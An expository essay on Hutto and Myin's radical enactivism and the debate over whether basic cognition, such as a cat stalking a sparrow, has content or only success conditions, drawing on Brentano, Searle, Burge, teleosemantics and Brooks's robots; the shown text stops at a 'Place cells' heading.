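# Basic cognition without content: Hutto and Myin's radical enactivism and the objection from satisfaction conditions

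## Intentionality, content and the conditions under which a state is correct

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who developed radical enactivism, hold that basic cognition is interaction between an organism and its environment and has no content. They call cognition basic if it does not depend on public language or cultural symbols. Basic cognition in this sense includes nearly everything other animals do and much of what people do. On their view, a cat stalking a sparrow is directed at the sparrow, but nothing in the cat represents the sparrow as being any particular way. They think content arises only with language and shared practices of making claims.

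Critics answer that content is a wider notion than Hutto and Myin allow. A cat stalking a sparrow may catch it or lose it, so the stalk has a condition under which it succeeds. On one common use of the word "content", an activity with such a condition may already have content. It is hard to tell how much the two sides disagree, and how much they use the word in different senses, without the philosophical vocabulary for discussing content. Philosophers developed most of that vocabulary before enactivism existed, and for other purposes.

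### Directedness and representation

Intentionality is the directedness of a mind or an organism at something. A belief about the weather has it, and so does a wish for coffee. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can send its arrows at different targets. Intentions in the everyday sense, such as intending to go out, are only one kind of intentional state, and fearing that it will rain is another. A thought might be about a particular sheep because it resembles that sheep, or because it goes back causally to an encounter with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both answers, and neither is obviously right.

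Modern discussion of intentionality starts with Franz Brentano, who took the idea from medieval philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Every mental phenomenon, Brentano wrote, "includes something as object within itself": when we love, we love something, and when we judge, we affirm or deny something. Brentano makes three claims in this passage: that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, that these objects have a peculiar status, which he called intentional inexistence, and that all mental states, and nothing else, have this directedness.

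The fact that the objects of thought need not exist has caused the most trouble. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano saw this problem and suggested in a 1911 appendix that thinking of something is perhaps not a relation but only "quasi-relational". The problem gives philosophers a reason to appeal to representations. A representation is a state that stands for something and presents it as being some way, and a thinker can be in such a state even when the thing it stands for does not exist.

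By the late twentieth century hardly anyone distinguished directedness from representation. The two are equated at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality, where to credit mental states with intentionality "is to say that they are mental representations or that they have contents". Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, calls this the Equivalence Thesis and describes it as an almost undisputed assumption in cognitive science. Brentano, however, wrote of "reference to a content" and "direction toward an object" together, and it is not clear whether he meant one idea or two.

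Hutto and Myin need intentionality and content to be distinct. Schlicht also separates them, but does not accept all of Hutto and Myin's view. Schlicht proposes that the whole organism is directed at things, while its mental states and the mechanisms beneath them represent things. A simple creature could then be directed at things around it without representing any of them, and would need representations only for things that do not exist. So one can give up the Equivalence Thesis without becoming a radical enactivist.

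### Vehicle and content

A representation's vehicle is the physical state, such as a pattern of neural activity, and its content is what that state conveys about its object. A news story printed on paper and read out on the radio has two vehicles but one content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes two senses of "content". The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are what its stories convey. Most philosophers of perception now use the second sense, so finding a lot of activity inside a skull would not settle whether any of it has content.

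The content of a state also differs from the object the state is about. In an example adapted from the logician Gottlob Frege, Ava looks up in the evening and believes that Hesperus is shining. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names some other planet, although both names refer to Venus. On Frege's approach, the two contents differ in their mode of presentation, the way the planet appears to her or the way she picks it out.

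Radical enactivists accept that the stalking cat's brain is active, but they deny that this activity carries content. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) say in *Extensive enactivism* that where there is no content there are no vehicles of content either, so the distinction between the two does not apply to basic minds.

Hutto and Myin quote the philosopher Tim Crane's 1992 definition of content. A state with content "represents the world as being a certain way", so it has what Crane calls a correctness condition, the condition under which it represents correctly. For example, the belief that the shop is open presents the shop as open, and it is correct if the shop is open.

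Crane's definition explicitly commits him to the claim that whatever has content has a correctness condition. It less plainly commits him to the further claim that whatever has a condition under which it succeeds thereby has content. The objection to radical enactivism requires something close to this further claim, so much depends on what counts as a correctness condition.

### Truth, accuracy and satisfaction

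Sentences have truth conditions. "The last bus leaves at eleven" is true if the last bus leaves at eleven and false if it does not. Unlike the quality of a drawing, its truth does not come in degrees.

A map has accuracy conditions rather than truth conditions. A street map of Lisbon can be accurate, though we wouldn't quite call it true, and it can be more accurate about the main roads than about the alleys. Philosophers often treat perception in a similar way. Someone who doesn't realise she is looking into a mirror may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her, and it is natural to call her experience inaccurate.

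Something can mislead people without itself having accuracy conditions, a point that matters beyond perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car in the driveway, which can mislead a visitor into thinking that the neighbour is at home even though the car itself is not inaccurate. The argument that experiences do have accuracy conditions therefore also relies on people's intuitions about when an experience, and not merely the belief based on it, is accurate. Some philosophers explain those intuitions away and attribute all the error to the belief.

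Orders have satisfaction conditions, in the narrow sense of that phrase. "Shut the door" is neither true nor accurate, but the order succeeds only if the person who hears it shuts the door. Desires and goals work in much the same way. Suppose Ava wants it to rain. The content of her desire, that it rain, can be true or false. On a dry day it is false, and her desire is unsatisfied. But the desire itself is not false, and she has made no mistake in having it. Unlike a belief, a desire does not inherit the truth or falsity of its content.

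"Correctness conditions" is the umbrella term for truth, accuracy and satisfaction conditions. It is a little awkward for desires, since nobody calls a desire correct because it came true, but the alternatives are worse. The most common alternative, due largely to Searle, is to use "satisfaction conditions" for all three, which gives that phrase both a narrow and a wide sense.

### Direction of fit and Searle's wide sense

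The background is a story about shopping from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a woman sends her husband to the grocery store with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the checkout, the two lists contain the same items. Michael Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, also titled *Intention*, describes how each man would correct a mismatch between list and basket. The detective would change his list, while the shopper would change what is in the basket.

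Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has word-to-world direction of fit because its words have to match the world, while the husband's has world-to-word direction of fit because the basket has to match the words. Assertions and predictions have the same direction of fit as the detective's list, and commands have the same direction as the husband's. The difference comes from what each man is using his list for, not from the items on it, since both lists could read "eggs, flour, salt".

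In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle extended this apparatus from the theory of speech acts, which studies what people do in speaking, to the mind as a whole. Georgalis (2022) summarizes the resulting account in *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality*. An intentional state has a psychological mode, such as believing or desiring, and a representative content. Beliefs have mind-to-world direction of fit, like the detective's list. Desires and intentions have world-to-mind direction of fit. Sorrow has neither, because a person who is sorry about something takes for granted that it has happened, and the sorrow itself requires no change in the world.

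The content of an intentional state provides its conditions of satisfaction, a phrase Searle uses for the truth of a belief, the fulfilment of a desire and the carrying out of an intention. Visual experience also has conditions of satisfaction, but these include a causal requirement, as Baumgartner and Klawitter explain in *Intentionality of perception*. For the experience of seeing a table to meet its conditions, there must be a table there and the table must cause the experience. A hallucination of a table would not meet them, even if it happened to match a table that was there.

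One attraction of Searle's theory is how it handles Brentano's problem of intentional states whose objects do not exist. Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth, which does not exist. If every intentional state must have an object, his desire must have one too, presumably a non-existent one. On Georgalis's reading, Searle does not need such an object, because the desire has conditions of satisfaction that specify what it is a desire for, even though nothing meets them. Its content alone makes it about the fountain. This is a strong argument for the view that directedness requires content, though it is weaker for a cat looking at a live sparrow than for thoughts about things that do not exist.

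Perhaps a state has to meet few requirements to have conditions of satisfaction in this wide sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts, the notion generalises that of truth: an assertion is satisfied when it is true, and an order is satisfied when someone carries it out. The entry also notes that the notion is coarse, since asserting that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and merely conjecturing it are different acts with the same conditions of satisfaction. So we can know something's conditions of satisfaction, or what would count as its success, without knowing much about what kind of thing it is.

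Searle also uses "representation" in an undemanding sense. He complained that there is "probably no more abused term in the history of philosophy", and said that he could in principle do without it, since he uses it only as shorthand for the logical notions of content, mode, direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. Calling a belief a representation in this sense does not imply that there is a picture or a sentence in the head. A critic who says that animals have representations in Searle's sense is therefore claiming less than it seems, and an enactivist does not contradict that claim by denying that there are inner pictures.

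Searle disagrees with Hutto and Myin about whether content comes before language. Baumgartner and Klawitter report that, for Searle, language gets its power to represent from the intentionality of the mind. He takes perceiving and acting to be the biologically primary forms of intentionality, and holds that they have conditions of satisfaction before there is any language. He explains mental states by comparing them with speech acts only because speech acts are easier to grasp. Hutto and Myin agree that perceiving and acting come first and that both are directed at the world, but they hold that content begins with the public practices that Searle treats as derivative.

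### Enactivism

Enactivism developed in opposition to the view, long standard in cognitive science, that the brain turns sensory input into inner representations and uses them to direct behaviour. On the standard view, in Schlicht's example, a person looking at a coffee mug processes retinal input piece by piece into a detailed three-dimensional image, which can then guide the hand. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that cognition is something an organism does in its surroundings, and that organism and environment shape each other in the process. Some enactivists, including Thompson, have since stressed the self-organisation that they think life and mind share, while others, such as Alva Noë, have stressed the role of bodily movement in perception. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto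 and Myin argue that basic minds have no content, only a directedness that they call ur-intentionality. Their *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) adds an account of how content could arise from sociocultural practices. Hutto and colleagues allow that some basic, contentless cognition may be quite sophisticated.

All parties can accept that a cat stalking a sparrow succeeds if it catches the sparrow and fails if it does not. They disagree about whether that is enough for content. The question is whether the activity, or something in the animal, must represent the world as being a certain way, or whether an activity can have a success condition that is not the content of anything.

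## Hutto and Myin's case for basic cognition without content

Hutto and Myin think that an activity can have a success condition that is not the content of anything, and that most cognition is like this. To make that believable, they have to explain how a cat can be directed at a sparrow if nothing in the cat represents the sparrow. Their lengthy criticisms of other people's theories of content don't explain this.

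### Cognition as interaction

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, Hutto reduces the view to two theses. According to the Embodiment Thesis, basic cognition consists of patterns of interaction between an organism and its surroundings, spread out over space and time. The cat creeps forward, the sparrow hops, the cat freezes, and each movement changes what the other animal does next. Hutto calls such interactions "loopy, not linear". A linear account would run from the light on the cat's retina through inner processing to a movement of the legs, and would count only the inner processing as cognition. On the Embodiment Thesis, cognition is the whole loop, and the brain is one part of it.

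The Developmental-Explanatory Thesis concerns why the cat interacts with sparrows in this way. Hutto holds that the cat's past interactions with its environment, together with the environment's current state, explain this completely. A kitten that pounces on hundreds of things, missing most of them, develops certain habits and skills. The pouncing changes the animal, but Hutto sees no need to add that it gives the animal a store of knowledge about sparrows.

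Someone could accept that cognition is a loop through the world and still think that parts of the loop carry content. Noë, for example, thinks that experience can represent how things are. So in *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) also reject the thesis they call CIC, short for "cognition necessarily involves content".

Taken alone, this denial is a weak claim, because a single contentless case, perhaps a bacterium swimming towards sugar, would make it true. But Hutto and Myin also say that embodied interaction, and nothing more, best explains "the vast sea of what humans do and experience". No single case could establish this far stronger claim. The two claims are easy to confuse, and in the argument over Hutto and Myin's examples, the critics often attack the strong one while Hutto defends the weak one.

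### How much counts as basic

In the introduction to *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin attribute basic cognition to bacteria and plants as well as to animals and people. An organism may respond to things around it "in quite complex and temporally removed ways" without representing them. In *Enacting anti-representationalism*, Steiner (2014) gives reaching, grasping and keeping track of where someone else is looking as typical human examples. Linguistic judgement and intelligent planning are not basic.

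Suppose Ava finds the light switch in the dark and then catches a glass as it slides off the kitchen counter. Hutto and Myin count both acts as basic cognition, which they think has no content. On their view, her thinking does have content when she concludes that the milk has gone off and that she should buy more.

Steiner doubts that the line is so easy to draw in human beings, who acquire most of their skills among people who talk to them and correct them. If content comes from sociocultural practices, and Ava learned to handle glasses within such practices, then by Hutto and Myin's own standard her catch may have content too, and very little human cognition would be left without it. Hutto and Myin can answer that content depends on practices of making claims, and that a child can learn to hold a glass around other people without claiming anything. This seems right for the glass, but less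 obviously right for laying a table or pouring flour up to a line on a measuring jug, since these skills make little sense apart from what people say about them.

Hutto and Myin deny that Ava's catching the glass involves content, and in 2013 they used "content" broadly. In the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Hutto recalls that they allowed in the book's preface that "there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction". Content in this sense need not be propositional or concern truth.

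This is a surprising principle for Hutto and Myin to allow, since a critic needs one of just this kind to argue that a stalk has content because it can succeed or fail. They must then deny that the stalk's success condition is a condition of satisfaction. Their later wording is more careful. Content-involving acts specify or state how things are, in ways that can be true or accurate, whereas ur-intentionality, they write, "lacks correctness conditions conceived of in representational terms". The final qualification allows for success conditions of some other, biological sort, and much of their case depends on whether there are any.

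Hutto and Myin still accept that some thoughts, such as Ava's thought about the milk, have content. They reject eliminativism about content, the view that there isn't any and that people who talk of beliefs being about the weather are under an illusion, and call it a "scorched-earth" position. They also reject what they call "really radical enactivism", on which no cognition involves content. They accept that they must explain where content comes from, and they look for its origin in language and shared practices. Soutif and Márquez (2021), in *On Ur-intentionality*, describe their view as a soft eliminativism, partly because Hutto and Myin replace the content they remove from basic minds with something else.

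Steiner proposes that the view is radical because Hutto and Myin deny that any brain state has content by nature. Many philosophers think that some brain states do, whether or not their owner takes part in any social or linguistic practice. An advantage of this formulation is that it doesn't rely on a sharp line between basic cognition and the rest. Whether or not Ava's skill with the measuring jug counts as basic, any content it has would come from the practices she grew up in.

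### Having a target without describing it

Hutto and Myin replace content with ur-intentionality. The German prefix *ur-* means "original" or "primal". *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* traces the term to a paper by Hans Muller on Carl Sachs's work about animal minds. Hutto and Satne (2015) explain in *The natural origins of content* that they want such a notion because they think philosophers will make no progress on content until they give up "the pivotal assumption that intentionality is always and everywhere contentful".

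The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, explain how the account applies to it. Some state of the frog's eye or brain covaries with small, dark things moving nearby, which near a pond are usually flies. Covariance cannot make that state about flies, because it runs in both directions. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but its age equally carries information about its rings, and nobody thinks a tree's age is about anything.

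Natural selection introduces the asymmetry. Among the frog's ancestors, those whose tongues shot out when this state occurred caught flies, ate them and left more descendants. Today's frogs inherited the state because their ancestors used it to feed themselves, and they use it in the same way. Individual learning can play a similar part within a lifetime. In a passage that *Behaviourism Redux* discusses, Hutto and Satne appeal to both natural selection and learning histories to explain why an organism responds to some things and not others.

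This history also determines what the frog is directed at. Its ancestors flourished by eating flies, so it is directed at flies. It doesn't have to describe them to itself as flies, or as anything else. No part of its brain has to be about them either, because the directedness belongs to the frog as a whole. Hutto wrote in 2008 that such directedness is "an attitude of the whole organism expressed in their behaviour". Schlicht agrees on this point.

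Suppose an experimenter rolls a dark metal pellet past the frog and the frog swallows it. Something has gone wrong, since the reflex did not evolve for eating metal. On a theory with content, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly or as food. Hutto and Myin think the frog has missed its target without getting anything wrong about the pellet, since it never took the pellet to be one thing or another. Soutif and Márquez summarize this as "where there is no take, there is no mistake".

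One attraction of the account is that it removes an old puzzle about whether a frog represents a fly, a small moving black dot, or food. The success of the frog's ancestors doesn't settle the question, because the same things fitted all three descriptions. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this problem, remarked that Darwin has no interest in "what description you eat them under". This indeterminacy is a problem for a theory of content. Hutto and Myin, writing about *Evolving Enactivism*, say that it disappears once we think of the frog as having a target without specifying it, since there is then no description for a theory to get right.

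But a relation that holds however its object is described may not look much like a mental one. In *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen compares it to wrestling. If you wrestle with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, you are wrestling with him whether or not you know how tall he is. Matthen asks how cognition differs from this, or from having your hair warmed by the sun.

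Hutto and Myin can use selection history to give a decent answer about the hair. The frog's tongue shoots out because such strikes fed earlier frogs, whereas the warming of hair in sunlight isn't explained by warm hair having led our ancestors to the sun and helped them survive. As for wrestling, they could agree that it is cognition, as Matthen suspects they would. A wrestler adjusts his grip to an opponent who is adjusting his own, which is an excellent example of the Embodiment Thesis.

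Abramova and Villalobos raise a related worry. Responding to some things and not others is very common. Water, for example, mixes with wine but not with oil. A candle flame even keeps itself going by interacting selectively with its surroundings, though it isn't alive. This raises the question of whether the flame is ur-intentional.

This objection is weaker against Hutto and Myin than against enactivists who, like Thompson, start from self-maintenance. Hutto and Myin appeal to natural selection, which doesn't explain why a flame draws in oxygen. But Abramova and Villalobos also suspect that observers project directedness onto animals. Selection explains where the frog's tongue goes, and one may wonder what it adds to say that the frog is directed at flies. Hutto and Myin have less to say about this, beyond insisting that the frog's success is no accident.

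Hutto and Myin do answer a related objection, that without content the frog is just a stimulus-response mechanism. They agree with the philosopher Fermín Fulda that this is a false choice between representation and mere mechanism, because a living thing can adapt flexibly to its circumstances without representing anything. They add that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal without the animal representing them as being that way.

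Soutif and Márquez think that the account still misses something, and they give the example of a dog, Fido, who usually chases a cat called Tabby. One day he chases her twin, Tibby, up a tree. In a sense he is after Tabby, because he has mistaken Tibby for her. An account that gives Fido a target but no mode of presentation seems to leave this out. Hutto and Myin might appeal to learning. Fido has usually chased Tabby, so perhaps he is directed at Tabby even though he is chasing Tibby, much as the frog is directed at flies even when it catches a pellet.

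The other case, in which Fido barks up a tree that has no cat in it, is harder for Hutto and Myin. They can say that his prey-catching equipment has failed to do what it evolved to do, but it also fails when he sees the cat clearly and the cat outruns him. Only barking up the wrong tree looks like a failure of perception. A theory that attributes a false or inaccurate content to Fido can immediately distinguish the two failures. Hutto and Myin would have to distinguish them by what went wrong in the interaction, perhaps by whether Fido was responding to a cat at all.

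### Teleosemiotics

Hutto and Myin base their account of ur-intentionality mostly on the work of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who both wanted to explain content. Dretske begins with an inner state that covaries with something in the environment. If learning gives that state control over some movement because of what it covaries with, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. Once it has this function, it can fail to perform it, and Dretske concludes that it represents. Millikan emphasizes whatever uses the state, which in the frog is the system for catching prey. On her theory, roughly, the state represents whatever had to be there for its use to help the frog's ancestors.

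Theories of this sort are called teleosemantics, and Hutto and Myin regard them as the best available for explaining intentionality in natural terms. They keep the covariance, the functions and the history, but drop the last step, where the state acquires content. They call the result teleosemiotics, a theory of how animals respond to signs that have no content. They drop the last step because, they argue, biological norms are not norms of truth or accuracy.

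In his replies to Piccinini, Hutto distinguishes three verdicts on Dretske and Millikan: that they explain truth-conditional content, that they explain some lesser kind of content, or that they explain no content but do explain a special involvement between organisms and parts of their environments. He and Myin accept the third. In 1999, however, Hutto defended a modest version of Millikan's theory on which simple creatures have nonconceptual content. He later dropped the claim about content and kept the rest of the theory.

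Hutto and Myin's main argument for removing content from basic cognition is that nothing is lost. They say that correspondences between an insect's states and its surroundings are enough to explain how it finds its way home, and that describing these correspondences as contents adds nothing to biologists' explanations.

In the discussion of Hutto and Myin's post, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a difficult case to them. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly. Over time its song comes to match the one it heard, but this never happens if the bird has lost its hearing. Thomson argues that the bird has stored a template of the adult's song and hears how far its own attempts fall short. Some neurons in the bird's brain respond to recordings of the adult's song before the bird can sing.

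Myin replied that hearing the adult changes the young bird's brain in ways that affect how it later learns to sing. The changes correspond in structure to the song, which is why the bird learns that song rather than another. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. Thomson answered that such a correspondence is information, and that once it has a function and guides behaviour, it is a representation in the same way that a map of New York is.

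Myin and Thomson agree about what happens in the bird. Myin can say that a structural change could have the same effects whether or not we call it a template. But his account still needs the change to serve as something for the bird's singing to approach, and this is hard to describe without words like "match" and "error". He could reply that a thermostat also brings a room closer to a set temperature, and we need not suppose that it makes any claim about the room. That reply depends on the assumption that content requires something like a claim, which Thomson does not share.

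### Two robots and a hand

In 2013 Hutto and Myin cited robots from the decade around 1990 in support of the Embodiment Thesis. The best known are Rodney Brooks's, one of which wandered around a room without bumping into things. Engineers traditionally built such a machine to map its surroundings, with itself at the centre, and then work out a route. Brooks described a different design in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), and Matthen quotes his description at length.

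Every second, one unit of the robot converts sonar readings into distances and directions and passes them to two other units. One checks whether anything is directly ahead and, if so, sends a signal to halt. The other treats each obstacle as repelling the robot with a force that follows an inverse square law, so an obstacle at half the distance repels it four times as strongly. No central unit combines the readings into a lasting picture of the room or decides what to do about them. Brooks denied that the machine used symbols with meanings, and said that at most "one number is passed from a process to another".

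Barbara Webb built a robot with microphones and circuits that found the source of a cricket's song much as a female cricket finds a singing male. A cricket's ears are on its front legs and are connected by an air-filled tube, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube. At the pitch of the male's song, these sounds combine to make the eardrum nearer to him vibrate more strongly. The neuron on that side fires sooner, and the female turns that way. This mechanism works well only for songs with the right pitch and rhythm, so she doesn't need to identify the song first and then work out its direction.

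Hutto and Myin infer that "continuous, temporally extended interactions" with the world guide such machines, which have no stored knowledge of it. If what the machines do counts as cognition, there can be cognition without content.

Their human example is the hand, which is also the subject of Hutto's *Radically enactive cognition in our grasp* (2013). On their view, Ava needs no inner image of a mug to pick it up. She starts to reach, her hand opens as it approaches, and the feel of the handle adjusts her grip. Thousands of earlier reaches have prepared her body to do this. Hutto suggests, without quite demonstrating, that principles like those behind the robots, "or something near enough", may be all we need to explain such skill. This is plausible for the way Ava's fingers close on the handle, but less plausible for her reaching to the left because she left the mug there ten minutes ago.

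According to Matthen, even Brooks's robot has content. Brooks himself describes the readings that the sonar unit passes on as a "map". Matthen grants that the machine doesn't know what its numbers mean, but says the question is whether they mean anything. Nobody could understand why the parts are connected as they are without knowing that the numbers give the positions of obstacles. Matthen argues that the robot senses things as having a location, and that this makes it directed at them and not merely in causal contact with them.

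Hutto and Myin quote with approval Anthony Chemero's remark that once we have explained a system's behaviour by describing how it and its environment affect each other, a representational story doesn't help us predict anything further. Matthen replies that we may fail to see what a robot's routine is for until we notice that it keeps the robot away from furniture.

Matthen is right about that, but it does not establish that the robot has states with content. To understand the robot we need to know what its numbers covary with and what Brooks wanted them to do, and teleosemiotics allows for both covariance and function. The map itself is better evidence for Matthen. A reading that puts a chair at two metres when it is at three seems inaccurate by a metre, just as a street map can be inaccurate. Hutto and Myin would have to say that the covariance has failed, so the robot may swerve too early,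 and that "inaccurate" is our word for this.

Both sides face a further difficulty, because the robot's functions come from its designer, Brooks, rather than from natural selection. If its map has content, the content may be borrowed from him, as a petrol gauge gets its meaning from the people who make and read it. Borrowed content would not threaten Hutto and Myin, who think that language users have contentful thoughts. But a robot with no evolutionary history is also a poor example of ur-intentionality, whatever it may show about behaviour without inner models.

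### Whether the examples scale up

Piccinini is willing to grant that the robots have some sort of cognition and manage without representations. But he says it doesn't follow from a robot that avoids chairs that most of cognition works the same way, and he finds that conclusion implausible given how long people have been trying to extend such explanations to anything sophisticated. Many animals, for example, hide food in thousands of places and find it again later, and he says the only explanation we have for this involves processing representations.

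Hutto replied that he and Myin had not argued in that way. He said that the robots, if appearances are right, are an existence proof that cognition without content is possible. He accepted that if explaining even these robots requires content, then radical enactivism "is false across the board". He called the reach of contentless explanations a wager, to be settled by a long programme of research. The book was meant to prepare for that research by showing that nobody has a theory of content good enough to rule the wager out.

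This succeeds in defending the weak claim, provided that the robots really are cognitive. Another participant in the discussion asked where the book argues for that, and Piccinini thought that it relied on intuition. It does little to support the claim about the vast sea of human activity. If representationalists lack a satisfactory theory of content, they cannot use one to rule out radical enactivism, but it doesn't follow that radical enactivists can explain how a jay finds its acorns.

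Matthen explains more exactly why the step from robots to animals is a large one. Brooks's robot stores nothing, whereas even very simple animals learn. Eric Kandel found that the sea hare, a marine slug with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to change when it withdraws its gill. Matthen more or less allows that this could be described as a small rewiring, with no representation involved. But if a dog has learned to expect its dinner at five and dinner doesn't come, it will sit by its bowl, whine, pester its owner and drool. One piece of learning affects many kinds of behaviour, some voluntary and some not. Matthen thinks it unlikely that the dog has been rewired separately for each of them, and concludes that they all draw on a single representation.

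He also points out that Webb's robot does only one thing. A real cricket has to eat and sleep as well as mate, and when it is hungry something must suppress its interest in song. Matthen thinks this requires messages between parts of the cricket, with meanings such as "I am hungry". This is the weaker of his two arguments, because hunger could damp the response to song directly, as a hand on a guitar string stops the note, without any message. The argument from the dog is harder to answer, since what the dog has learned seems to be available for whatever it does next.

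Even sympathetic readers have wanted more from Hutto and Myin here. Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, found their criticisms of other theories largely compelling but their own account of perception too thin to inspire much confidence. Their second book has chapters on perceiving, imagining and remembering, but these mostly argue that existing theories can do without content in basic cases. In *Book Review: Evolving Enactivism*, Ed Baggs (2017), who doesn't favour representations either, complained that they describe hardly any experiments, although the research traditions they count as allies had been producing results for more than thirty years. He was also struck by their admission that joining them means betting on "an emerging rather than established paradigm".

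Food-hiding animals show how much Hutto and Myin still have to explain. Myin could say of a jay, as he said of the songbird, that each act of hiding an acorn changes the bird so that it later returns to that spot. This sounds like an alternative to memory with content when there is one acorn, but a jay that hides several thousand must carry as many separate changes, each of which corresponds to a different place and takes effect only when the bird goes looking. The more precisely one describes these changes, the more they resemble what Piccinini would call stored representations, and the more Hutto and Myin's case depends on showing that this resemblance is not enough for content.

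## The view that animals and brains have content of a modest kind

Many of Hutto and Myin's opponents credit animals and brains with content of a modest kind, roughly like that of a map. A street map of Lisbon can show a tram stop on the wrong corner, even though it makes no statements about tram stops. Content of this kind has accuracy conditions, so it can be wrong, but it isn't propositional, meaning that it doesn't consist of claims such as "the acorn is under the oak". Someone can therefore hold that a jay stores representations of where its acorns are without holding that it has beliefs about acorns or sentences in its head.

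### Between bacteria and believers

Hutto and Satne's proposed account of the natural origins of content uses theories based on natural selection to explain ur-intentionality and theories based on social practices to explain content. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, replied that this division leaves out most of what cognitive science studies.

Coelho Mollo applies "content" to any state with truth, accuracy or satisfaction conditions. Beliefs and desires have what he calls intentional content. The spatial maps in a rat's brain are not beliefs, but they have what he calls representational content. He agrees with Hutto and Satne that some organisms are directed at things without having any content.

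Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to the Earth's magnetic field, which the bacteria follow to escape toxic surroundings. Philosophers have argued about what the particles represent. Coelho Mollo thinks they represent nothing, because they cannot be correct or incorrect.

Coelho Mollo thinks a rat is different. A rat that grew up alone has never taken part in a practice of making claims. Yet neuroscientists explain how it finds its way by appeal to a map in its hippocampus, a part of the brain that matters for memory, and a map can be right or wrong about where things are. According to an influential theory in developmental psychology, human infants have representations of objects, numbers and agents before anyone has taught them anything. Coelho Mollo finds it implausible that the rat and the infant have only ur-intentionality, as Hutto and Satne have to say.

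Coelho Mollo admits that the objection assumes mainstream cognitive science, with its inner representations. If radical enactivism is true, Hutto and Satne haven't left out anything between bacteria and creatures with beliefs. So he hasn't refuted them, but he has shown that rival schools can't join the project they were invited to share without first giving up content in perception and memory. And if radical enactivists failed to explain without content how a rat remembers a route, they couldn't fall back on saying that remembering routes involves content, since on their account a rat would then be unable to do it.

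### Burge on perception

Coelho Mollo's best candidate for content without belief is perception, and here he relies on the philosopher Tyler Burge. In *Perception* (2022), Burge treats perceiving as the most primitive kind of mind that represents anything, and takes its content to have an iconic format, more like a picture than a sentence. An animal's perception need not have the form of a sentence just because we use sentences to describe what it perceives.

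Like Coelho Mollo, Burge does not attribute representation to bacteria. He complains that philosophers who find representation wherever a correlation has a function use the word "so liberally as to debase it". For him, perception begins with perceptual constancy. If Ava carries a white plate from a sunny garden into a dim kitchen, far less light reaches her eye from the plate, but it still looks white. Her visual system has separated the plate's colour from the brightness of the light. On Burge's view, it represents the plate and not merely the light on her retina, so it can be wrong about the plate.

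Burge's test for representation gives a reason to call this accuracy, and not just a steady response to plates. According to *Burge on Perception and Representation*, an account of one of his talks, Burge thinks a state represents if scientists cannot explain how it arises without mentioning the conditions under which it would be correct. The states that vision science studies seem to meet this test. Vision scientists want to know how the brain gets from an ambiguous pattern of light to the colour of a plate, and it is hard even to state that problem without the idea of getting the colour right.

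Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, argues that this appeal to science fails to show that perceptual states have accuracy conditions by their nature, though it may support some other kind of representationalism. Hutto and Myin deny that constancy is enough for content. They can say that an animal responds to a plate more dependably if its responses follow the plate and not the light, and it isn't obvious why being more dependable should make those responses accurate or inaccurate. Burge's best answer is that vision scientists constantly talk of error, but this answer depends on the assumption that such talk helps to explain something.

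### Content by resemblance

Burge thinks the sciences can take representation as basic, so he doesn't try to explain it in other terms. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie try to explain it by proposing that a mental state represents an object by resembling it, as an X-ray image represents a bone. The resemblance is structural, since nothing in the brain looks like a bone. One system structurally resembles another if the physical relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the other's parts. On a map of Sydney, the distances between marks preserve the proportions between distances in the city. In a mercury thermometer, the column is higher when the room is warmer. O'Brien and Opie call such representations analog, and contrast them with words, which generally look and sound nothing like the things they stand for.

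In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto (2019) describe an argument that resemblance gives a state content. A state can resemble its object more or less closely, so it can be more or less accurate. It therefore has accuracy conditions, and anything with accuracy conditions has content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reject the argument, but it is attractive because it seems to give content a causal role. The physical shape that makes the state resemble its object can also have effects.

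O'Brien gives the example of a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room warms up and turns off the heating when it has bent far enough. The curve of the strip corresponds to the temperature and also operates the switch, so O'Brien concludes that a content has turned off the heating. The dispute is about whether this correspondence is enough for content, even though the thermostat makes no claim about the room.

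Resemblance is also not enough for representation. A map of Sydney might happen to match the layout of part of New York without representing it. Sydney also resembles the map as much as the map resembles Sydney, but Sydney doesn't represent the map. Most defenders therefore add a condition about use or origin. A map represents Sydney if people use it to get around Sydney, and a pattern in a rat's brain represents a particular maze if the rat uses it in that maze or formed it while learning that maze.

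### Place cells

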